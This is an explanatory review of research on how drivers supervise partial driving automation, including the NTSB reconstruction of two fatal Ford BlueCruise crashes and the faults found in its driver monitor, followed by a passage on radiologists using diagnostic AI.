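Mica Endsley, who developed the method of freezing a simulated flight to question the pilot, recorded her own experiences driving a Tesla Model S for six months. Her records included problems with the automation and assessments of her situation awareness, and she published the results in 2017.

She experienced mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and a temptation to do other things while the car drove. Her awareness of the traffic became more variable. It could be better with the automation on, presumably because she had more attention for the cars around her, but she could also give that attention to something else. Steering and speed control, which are normally continuous, became a series of separate commands and decisions.

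A diary can record what the driver expected the car to do, which a camera cannot. Like the pilots' questionnaires, it leaves out any confusion the driver didn't notice and cannot show how common each kind of trouble is. A driver who plans to take notes also probably watches the car more closely than usual. Even Endsley, who had spent her career on this subject, experienced mode confusion.

### A safety driver and four cameras

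*Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* (Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) analysed video of twelve people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in England. Each drove for about 40 minutes with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Four cameras filmed the controls, the instrument display, the road and the inside of the car. All twelve had used simpler aids, such as cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead. The researchers gave them only a short introduction to Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, because Tesla's customers received no extra training when they bought the car.

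One researcher sorted the events in the videos into categories. A second person did the same for two of the videos independently, and their categories matched more than 90 percent of the time.

| Event | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Message to hold the wheel, after 60 seconds without hands | 20 | 11 |
| The same warning with a sound, 15 seconds later | 7 | 5 |
| Mode confusion | 5 | 4 |
| An activity unrelated to driving | 3 | 2 |
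| Order to take over immediately | 2 | 2 |
| Deliberate test of the system's limits | 2 | 2 |
| Collision warning | 1 | 1 |

In all five mode confusions, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. One driver tried to switch it on with the stalk beside the wheel and let go of the wheel, although the display showed that the car was still in manual mode. The driver then looked at the display and quickly took hold again. Another driver signalled to leave the motorway, wondered aloud whether the car would take the exit, and held both hands just off the wheel. A small push on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off, so nobody was steering. When the car missed the exit, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

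This error is simpler than most that researchers have found in pilots, who usually know that the autopilot is on but misjudge what it is doing. It could also be more dangerous, because a car soon leaves its lane when neither the driver nor the automation is steering.

With only twelve drivers, the share who would make this mistake on such a drive could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. The drive also gave them unusually many chances to make it, because the videos came from an experiment on handing over control. The car prompted the drivers to switch Autopilot on and off, and each switch could confuse them.

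Banks and colleagues put the time drivers spent hands-free at 21.75 minutes out of about eight hours. This equals 60 seconds for each of the 20 warnings, plus another 15 seconds for each of the seven that escalated. The figure therefore leaves out every hands-free spell shorter than a minute, so the true total was probably higher.

The safety driver affected what the cameras recorded. Most people probably drive more carefully beside an observer, though some may take more risks because someone is there to catch a mistake. Observers could also distract drivers, and one driver turned right round to talk to the experimenter. But the researchers counted a mode confusion when a driver said the car was in one mode while it was in another, and drivers might have said nothing if they had been alone.

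Banks and colleagues concluded that people should either keep doing part of the driving or hand over all of it to a car that needs no supervision. Twelve short drives with an early version of Autopilot cannot support that general a conclusion, but they show that alert and willing drivers can lose track of a simple fact about the car.

### A month in an instrumented car

A naturalistic study records people doing their ordinary activities, without assigning them tasks. Long-running programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Virginia Tech fit cars with cameras that film the driver, the dashboard and the road, and with devices that record the car's position and movements. Researchers sometimes have to use the dashboard footage to work out whether the automation was on. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a project led from Virginia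 Tech, developed software to help with this.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used MIT's recordings of 29 drivers around Boston who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. After about 90 minutes of training, the drivers used the car as they would their own. Analysts watched the video and noted when drivers did something that needed their hands and usually their eyes, such as holding a phone, eating or grooming. The analysis included only highway driving at more than 25 miles per hour.

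Volvo's dealers updated the car's partial automation, called Pilot Assist, twice during the study without the researchers asking them to. The first update made the steering cut out less often, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers therefore divided the drivers into those who drove before both updates (group A), between them (group B) and after both (group C). The table shows the percentage of driving time each group spent on distracting activities.

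| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to have been careful with Pilot Assist at first and then relaxed, but the figures for their last two weeks come from very little driving. The ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in that period. They were distracted for about nine of those minutes, in roughly two dozen episodes, and spent nearly all of that time on things like eating and grooming. One or two people eating while they drove could have produced much of the increase in distraction.

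IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary for the public, reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this was true only in the last two weeks. Over the whole month, with each figure weighted by hours driven, both groups were distracted for about 11 percent of the time they drove with Pilot Assist. When they drove by hand, the figure was 14 percent in group A and 12 percent in group B.

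Group C provides the better evidence. Its drivers used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours and were distracted for a third of that time, about twice the share when they drove manually. The difference was statistically significant in the first two weeks but not in the last two. These drivers had the newest software, but the researchers had also chosen them because they drove many highway miles and given them training that stressed the benefits of the automation. Any of these could have made them more distracted, and Reagan said the team could not be sure the software was responsible.

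Earlier in this project, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that after a month drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. This earlier result attracted more attention, but it came from the drivers in group A, so it does not count as separate support. In the later analysis, group A drove hands-free with Pilot Assist for less than four minutes in total during the last two weeks.

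Older data from Virginia Tech also suggest that experience matters. In a 2019 report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the university's researchers found that people who owned cars with partial automation were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when the automation was on as when it was off. People who had borrowed such a car for a few weeks were less distracted when the automation was on. Owners had more time to get used to the system, but they had also chosen to buy it and may have been people who wanted to do other things while driving.

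### Learning how long the car will wait

The Volvo drivers became used to the automation in general. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) looked more specifically at how people learn to deal with a car's warnings. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

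At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting slight turns of the wheel by the driver. If it detected none for a while, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers set off 3,858 of these sequences, about one every three miles, and stopped 98 percent of them at the silent first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. The drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore the reminders before the warnings became unpleasant.

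In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of the alerts but had not moved it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, this was true of only 43 percent. In both weeks, drivers who had let go took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back, but in the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner after the alert stopped. In 126 cases, drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands.

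The changes in behaviour varied greatly between drivers. Drivers received an average of 276 alerts, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few people must have received a large share. The statistical model allowed for differences in how often drivers set off alerts but applied the same rate of change to all of them. A few frequent users could therefore account for much of the increase.

Sixteen sequences ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver. Mueller and colleagues took the lockouts as a sign of prolonged inattention, but some of these drivers may have been holding the wheel, believing this was enough, and missed a silent message on a screen to one side. The video clearly showed the driver's hands in only nine of the 16 sequences, and in eight of those a hand was on the wheel when the first alert began. The researchers could rarely check where the drivers were looking, because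 darkness, sunglasses and other problems left gaps in the eye data for 11 of the 16.

The analysts also coded only the alerts and up to ten seconds before and after each one. In those periods, drivers looked away from the road more in the fourth week, by 9 percentage points, but they could have stayed as attentive as before during the rest of the trip.

### Different roads and missing crashes

In a naturalistic study, drivers decide when to switch the automation on, and they tend to do so when driving is easy. If they then look at their phones more, the cause may be the easy conditions rather than the automation. Restricting the analysis to highways, as Reagan and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but highway traffic and weather still vary.

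In a University of Utah project described in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, people made their daily commute for six to eight weeks in one of five cars with partial automation. Even on a familiar route, they used the automation less when the road was demanding. They tended to switch it on in the undemanding conditions in which people get tired anyway, so simply comparing their fatigue with the automation on and off would have made the automation look like the cause. Apart from listening to the radio, distracting activities did not increase much with the automation on, though the car's warnings became more frequent over the weeks.

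In the experimental part of the project, drivers responded to a signal while driving, a standard way to measure how much mental effort driving takes. The results suggested that driving took more effort with the automation on. Drivers may have been watching both the road and the car, as the system requires. This is evidence that people don't stop paying attention as soon as a car can steer, but drivers in an experiment have good reason to be attentive.

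*Driving with and without automation on the motorway* (2020) kept the road constant by having 21 people drive the same German motorway route twice, once with a Level 3 system and once without. Traffic still differed between the drives, and the drivers did not have the freedom of choice that makes a study naturalistic.

Carmakers can collect far more data than universities. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) used a year of recordings from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles to compare how long drivers looked at things inside the car with lane centring on and off. But the data included nothing about the drivers or their surroundings, so even with a larger sample, the comparison could not account for differences between roads. The systems may also have different effects on different roads. Virginia Tech's *Evaluation of Eyes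 Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* examined driving on roads with intersections, for which many of the systems are not intended, and found that drivers looked away from the road more when Level 2 automation was on.

Crashes are too rare for these studies to measure. American police record roughly one crash for every half a million miles driven, and the month-long Volvo and Tesla studies together analysed about 21,000 miles. Researchers would have to repeat both about 25 times to expect a single crash. They measure glances and hands instead because, in ordinary driving, looking away for longer makes a crash more likely. The same is probably true with partial automation, but nobody knows how much of the added risk the car offsets by staying in its lane and braking.

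Insurance claims cover enough driving to include many crashes. IIHS reports that studies of BMW and Nissan cars found no clear safety benefit from partial automation beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Such records usually show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so they cannot link the crash to what the driver was doing.

### Timing the take-over in a simulator

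Researchers can use a driving simulator to stage an emergency that might take years to occur in a road study. In a typical experiment, the automation drives for some minutes while the participant reads or plays a game. A broken-down car then appears ahead, and the system sounds a request to take over. Take-over time runs from the request to the driver's first real action, often defined as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by a tenth of its travel.

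In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of take-over time. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but individual experiments averaged from under one second to almost 20. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at another task.

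Drivers who react faster may take over less well. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds of warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more. Some drivers also take much longer than average. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over without any urgency, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

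Most of these experiments also leave out the hardest part of supervising a Level 2 car. They measure how long drivers take to respond after the system alerts them, but a Level 2 car may fail to detect a stopped truck and give no alert. The driver then has to notice both the truck and the car's failure to respond to it. Take-over times of two or three seconds are a better guide to Level 3, where the car is supposed to alert the driver when it can't continue on its own.

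*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared those 26 simulator drivers with the twelve Tesla drivers whose videos Banks later analysed. Drivers generally took over faster on the road. The paper also found strong correlations between the times in the two settings and concluded that simulators are valid for comparing conditions. But the two settings had different drivers, so the correlations could only match the spread of times in one group with the spread in the other, and any two lists of times sorted from fastest to slowest will correlate to some degree. The comparison also covered only calm, requested take-overs, because staging an emergency on a public motorway would be unethical.

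Simulators are better for comparing designs and stages of a drive, because every driver meets the same event. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), people waiting for a take-over request looked longer and more often at a display projected in front of them than at one lower down. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers checked their speed less often while the automation was driving than while they were handing over control or taking it back.

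A single session cannot show habits that take weeks to form. To get closer to daily use, researchers at the University of Nottingham had people repeat a commute in a simulated Level 3 car on several days. The RAC Foundation's report on the study, *Taking back control* (2019), quotes the foundation's director, who worried that drivers would need plenty of warning to put down their papers or close a laptop. Even repeated simulated drives carry no danger, so people may accept distractions that they would avoid at 70 miles per hour on a real road.

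### Hands-free driving and cameras that watch the driver

Many of the road studies above used cars that monitored attention by checking whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel. Newer hands-free systems instead use a camera to check where the driver's face or eyes are pointing.

In an early study of such a system, 14 people each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. Its Super Cruise system switched itself off 265 times in 5,514 miles, about once every 21 miles. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* that the share of glances at the road fell from 83 to 68 percent after the system switched off. Drivers seemed to be looking for information about what the automation was doing, just as they had to start steering. Better displays might shorten that search, but drivers would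 still have to look at a display to check the mode.

A research series from the German car industry association, VDA, is more favourable to hands-free driving. It found that drivers using hands-free systems watched the road at least as much as they did with systems that require hands on the wheel, and took no longer to intervene when the automation reached its limits. The reported explanation is that cameras that monitor glances make up for the disadvantage of having no hands on the wheel. The association's members sell these systems, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The result is plausible, though, because drivers can satisfy a steering sensor with a knee, while a camera at least checks which way they are facing.

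Drivers monitored by a camera can also learn to glance at the road just long enough to prevent an alert and then look away again, much as the Tesla drivers nudged the wheel and let go. Pnina Gershon, who worked on the Tesla and Cadillac studies, calls these "check behaviors" in the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), published after two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. She gives no figures for how often they occur. When a driver glances at a large central screen, it is also hard to tell whether they are reading the map or choosing music.

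Alerts clearly change what drivers do, since the Tesla drivers nearly always responded within seconds and learned to avoid the harsher stages. Whether alerts make drivers more attentive is much less certain. A good test would be to lend similar drivers the same model of car for several months, with camera monitoring for some and only a steering sensor for others, and record where they all looked.

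The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has proposed a shorter experiment. According to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026), 48 people would make four ten-minute drives in a simulator. Some would have a conventional monitor that tracks the head and eyes, and others a "contextual" one that also tracks heart rate, how the person is handling the car and whether they have looked at hazards. They would read strings of numbers aloud from a tablet as they drove, and at the end of the last drive they would have to act to avoid a collision. The experiment could show whether the contextual monitor helps a distracted driver react in time, but it would end long before anyone had learned to get around the monitor, which took the Tesla drivers a week or more.

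## Two crashes with hands-free driving as evidence about drivers

Crashes were too rare for the month-long road studies to measure, but accident investigators can reconstruct individual crashes. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, struck stopped vehicles on American highways at night, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

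BlueCruise is a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways Ford has approved, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In both crashes, neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

### What the cars recorded

Investigators took data from several devices in each car and from two programmes that send data to Ford over the air.

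| Source | What it records | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals and steering for the last 5 seconds | Complete | Complete |
| Driver-monitoring module | Gaze five times a second for the last 5 seconds, and one photograph | Complete | Complete |
| BlueCruise module | What the sensors detected in the last 2 seconds, with images of the road | Nothing | Complete, but the images are tiny |
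| Continuous data sent to Ford | Speed and mode, once a second | Stops 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from this trip |
| Gaze data sent to Ford | Changes in gaze, mode and alerts | Stops 6 seconds before | Stops 23 seconds before |

A federal regulation covers basic crash data, such as speed and braking, but does not require data about the automation. Ford chose to record that data. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the supplier of the monitoring system to read it. According to the NTSB, nobody outside the company could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help.

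Ford suggested that the San Antonio car had lost power before the BlueCruise module could save its data. But the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so it still had some power, and the investigators never found out why the module hadn't saved the data.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man driving to Houston hit a Honda that was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. He was going 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. Drinking may be why he had stopped, but the investigators could not tell.

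The Ford's driver told police he had been following directions to a charging station. He said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Police found no sign that he had been drinking.

The car had alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of one second. His gaze alternated between the central screen and the road: 1.4 seconds on the screen, 0.4 on the road, 1.6 on the screen, 0.4 on the road, 1.0 on the screen and 0.2 on the road.

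A photograph from two seconds before impact shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. He could have been drowsy, but the gaze record shows him looking at the screen at that moment, and people's eyes often appear half closed when they look down. The investigators found no other evidence of fatigue.

The NTSB calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That figure is slightly wrong, because the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so the long glance that triggered it was nearly over when the 30 seconds began. The data show that he looked away for at least 10 of those 30 seconds, which is still a third of the time.

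An attentive driver would probably have seen the Honda in time. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Neither the Ford's driver nor a witness remembered seeing lights on the Honda, so investigators examined its bulbs. One filament had stretched, as hot filaments do in a crash, so at least a brake light or a parking light was on. The witness had been driving ahead of the Ford, controlling her own speed, and had changed lanes to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash.

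The gaze data show that the driver looked at the screen, but they do not show what was on it. Investigators could not read the screen's memory, and they never obtained the records for his second phone. Their conclusion that the navigation display distracted him therefore depends partly on his account. The NTSB writes in its analysis that he reported glancing at the screen frequently, but according to its earlier summary of his interviews, he said only that he might have glanced at it and that he was definitely paying attention to the road.

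### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman driving at 72 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra in a work zone on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed him and the Prius's driver.

The driver had switched to hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash. The car alerted her for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, and according to the camera, her eyes were back on the road three seconds later. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system classed her as looking through the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But the photograph shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that time. Police could not extract the phone's contents, so nobody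 knows whether she was using an app.

She had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so investigators divided by 1.2, which gives 0.105. They then added the 0.01 to 0.025 that a body typically removes each hour, for the hours between the crash and the test. This puts her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19, roughly twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. A blood sample also contained the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken, so it is weak evidence of her state while driving.

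Two seconds before impact, the car's sensors were tracking a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had been in front of the Ford, swerved around the stopped cars, and then hit the barriers. The Elantra first appears in the data 0.4 seconds before impact.

The NTSB worked out from the shape of the road that a driver could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. That distance takes about 5 seconds to cover at the Ford's speed and 8 seconds at the speed limit. But the Genesis may have blocked the view for some of that time, and the BlueCruise module kept too little data to show for how long. The NTSB formally found that the Ford's driver had "adequate opportunity" to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. Its analysis supports only the weaker claim that an attentive driver keeping to the speed limit would probably have had time.

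### Testing the driver monitor

The investigators found two faults in how BlueCruise checks whether the driver is paying attention. The first is that a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds usually restarts the timer, which triggers the initial alert after the driver has looked away for five seconds. A driver could spend 4.8 of every 5 seconds looking at a screen without setting off an alert. In San Antonio, each of the driver's short glances restarted the timer, and the system classed him as attentive until he hit the Honda.

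Drivers are poor at spotting an unexpected stopped car in such short glances. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people could usually detect it in less than half a second. When only one in a hundred did, which is closer to conditions on a quiet highway at night, they missed 57 percent of the hazards.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter criteria. A car must alert the driver after three seconds of looking away, and when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road restarts that count. Under the three-second rule, the car would have alerted the San Antonio driver earlier in both of his long glances, though he was looking at the screen again about three seconds after his last alert. The cumulative rule might not have helped,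 because if he looked at the road for two seconds between the two long glances, the count could still have been below 10 seconds when he crashed.

The second fault concerns phones. To test whether the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, investigators put an exemplar driver, a stand-in for the real driver, in a parked Mach-E of the same model year. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the photograph from Philadelphia, then positioned his face, arms and hands to match the real driver's. Ford made the monitoring system behave as if BlueCruise were on and connected a display that showed how the system classified his gaze.

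He looked at markers just inside and just outside the area that counts as the windscreen. The markers were 2.6 to 3 inches from its edge, because the camera's error of up to 4.1 degrees amounts to about 2.6 inches at that distance. He did this with no phone, with a phone held upright and with one held sideways, and he also looked at the phone itself.

The system classified nearly all the markers correctly. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, it recorded him as looking at the instruments. When he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, it recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera points at the driver's face and cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

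The test used one man, three inches taller than the woman he stood in for, but one case is enough to show that the fault exists. Neither the test nor the gaze data shows whether she was looking at her phone or at the road, because the system would have recorded the same thing in either case.

### From looking away to "overreliance"

The NTSB concluded that both drivers' distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The San Antonio driver clearly let the car drive without checking it, but it is harder to show that he looked away because BlueCruise was on, since people also look at maps when they are steering. Each of his last three looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that American guidelines recommend for a glance at a built-in display.

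The two earlier glances are better evidence. At 75 mph a car travels about 550 feet in five seconds, and few people would look away for that long if they were steering. The driver had owned the car since it was new and seemed to understand BlueCruise, so he probably knew the system was steering and expected it to keep doing so.

The evidence from Philadelphia is much weaker. The investigators took the driver's failure to respond as a sign that she was disengaged, then used her disengagement to explain why she failed to respond. Critics of the concept of "complacency" object to this kind of circular reasoning. The photograph and the earlier alert are independent evidence, but alcohol could also explain why a driver facing the road did nothing.

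She may also have been driving badly before she turned on BlueCruise. Nearly two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was not engaged, the data show her travelling at 77 mph with her eyes off the road. The gaze reading may be unreliable, since the system is meant to monitor drivers while BlueCruise is engaged, but the speed is probably accurate. In its analysis, the NTSB attributed her disengagement "at least partially" to overreliance, but its official statement of the cause omits that qualification. It also wrote that it could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise, but later wrote that unfamiliarity played no part.

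The cars' limits also mattered in both crashes. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for a stopped vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. A sign or a bridge can register as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Drivers who have often felt the car slow for traffic could easily expect it to slow for a parked car too.

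Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such cut-off, but it brakes only when the radar and camera data together give high confidence in a hazard. In Philadelphia, the system detected the Elantra with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and highway speed. The main safety organisations had tested cars against a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

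The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started braking hard 146 feet before the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. According to a study of earlier crashes, this lower speed would have cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

In the Philadelphia crash, the car was going 72 mph where the posted limit was 45. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows the speed limit but lets drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above it. The investigators inferred that this feature was off because the car was 27 mph over the limit. But the car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, so the feature could have allowed 75. The investigators argued that the camera should have read the 45 mph signs and overridden the map, but the car did not record which limit it had detected or whether the feature was on.

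### Hindsight and the missing comparison

The San Antonio driver thought the road ahead was almost empty, and he may have looked at the screen the same way on many other trips without incident. Each look seems reckless to anyone reading the data because they know a Honda was ahead.

The recorders make this problem worse because the driver-monitoring module saves its detailed gaze data only after a crash, a sudden deceleration or emergency braking. Investigators have gaze data for the last five seconds before a crash but no similar record of uneventful driving, so they cannot tell whether this driver was looking away more than usual. The Tesla drivers routinely set off reminders without crashing, so an alert before a crash may not be unusual.

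Researchers could compare the half minute before each crash with other half minutes from the same driver on similar roads. Ford has some of the data needed for this, because its programme for gaze alerts covers a random selection of cars, including on ordinary trips. The NTSB reports no such comparison, and two crashes would be too few for one.

Finding more crashes is also difficult. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but only those they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents and Ford 35. The NTSB thought differences between the systems could not explain gaps this large. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars sent,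 but Ford's programmes did not even transmit whether the airbags had gone off.

The investigators can answer the charge of hindsight because the cars recorded the drivers' gaze before anyone knew there would be a crash, so the record does not depend on memory. The sight lines and the witness who changed lanes in San Antonio also help show what an attentive driver could have done, though one successful driver is a very small comparison group. In Philadelphia, the driver who avoided the stopped cars then lost control of her car.

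The evidence of faults in the monitoring system doesn't depend on hindsight, because the exemplar driver would have got the same results if nobody had crashed. Accident investigation is a good way to discover that something can go wrong, even when it cannot show how often it does.

Ford also had evidence from before the crashes. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential studies that Ford ran in 2018 and 2019. In the first, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system. A quarter wrongly believed that the car would correct itself if its steering failed and it left the lane, and 80 percent missed the first warning to take the wheel. When Ford tested the system it was developing, 60 percent of drivers had a similar false belief, and 10 percent did not respond to the first prompts to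 take over.

Ford told the newspaper that it had since improved the displays and messages, and that nearly everyone in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. The driver in San Antonio seems to have known what the system required of him, so even a perfect understanding would not have prevented the crash there.

### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short glances, tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road, and alert drivers soon enough to keep them from looking away for long. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict how far above the speed limit drivers can set their speed. It asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have similar monitoring, record how the automation was working, and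 automatically report serious crashes to the manufacturer. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines covering the whole system.

*Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* quotes Ford's public position that its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle". According to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, the company told regulators that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse. Ford's account is compatible with the investigators' findings, because the timer was designed to restart after 0.2 seconds.

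Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention, and that people had safely driven more than half a billion miles with it. The safety claim leaves out drivers who don't pay attention. To show that the technology is safer, Ford would also need to compare the record over those miles with that of similar cars driven by hand on the same highways.

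NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The investigation covers 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. In a letter to Ford that June, NHTSA (2025) listed four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. Drivers have also sent the agency more than 2,000 reports of problems with Ford's automated features. Ford counted about three dozen crashes among these reports, and nine of the crashes involved hands-free BlueCruise.

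A separate federal rule will require emergency braking in most new cars from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking at speeds up to about 90. In 2024, NHTSA also planned to consider requiring cars to include in their crash data how their automation was working, but it dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to store the status of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In the San Antonio crash, such a record could have shown whether the car detected the Honda.

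## Radiologists reading images with AI

Researchers who study radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, can use more methods than crash investigators can. They can watch radiologists at work, give many of them the same images to interpret, or randomly assign patients to screening with or without AI.

### Ten months in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on fieldwork in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers studied 40 radiologists, observing for more than 500 hours, taking notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and holding 33 interviews, most of them short conversations during the working day. The radiologists also taught, so they often explained their reasoning to students, and the researchers could write it down without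 asking.

In all three departments, doctors formed their own opinion first and then looked at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. The result differed from the doctor's opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw.

| Department | Images | What the AI provided | What doctors usually did when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | CT scans, viewed slice by slice | Circles around possible lung nodules | Investigated, and often changed their diagnosis |
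| Breast | Eight mammogram images per patient | Shapes around suspicious areas | Glanced at the area and moved on |
| Children's | One X-ray of the hand | The age of the child's bones, in years and months | Looked at the X-ray again and kept their own answer |

Chest radiologists searched for nodules, small spots in the lung that may be cancer, with the help of an AI that circled suspicious spots. When it circled one they had not noted, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One doctor rejected one of three circles he had not expected and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another put a case aside when the AI was out of service one afternoon, to wait until it was working again.

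A breast radiologist saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent under three minutes on each. The AI repeatedly marked things the doctors had already judged harmless, such as old scars, and one doctor said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The children's radiologists estimated bone age by comparing the X-ray with a book that has one standard picture for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, and the doctors could not see how anyone would arrive at that. They could check it only against the same X-ray and book. The algorithm could have produced a map of the parts of the X-ray that mattered most, but the hospital's version did not include one.

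Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to investigate an AI's result if it can settle a real doubt, if they have time, and if they have other evidence to compare it with. This is plausible, but the three departments also differed in the disease, the type of image and the AI, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most. The breast radiologists may have ignored their AI because it was less useful, but nobody measured how often each AI was right in this hospital.

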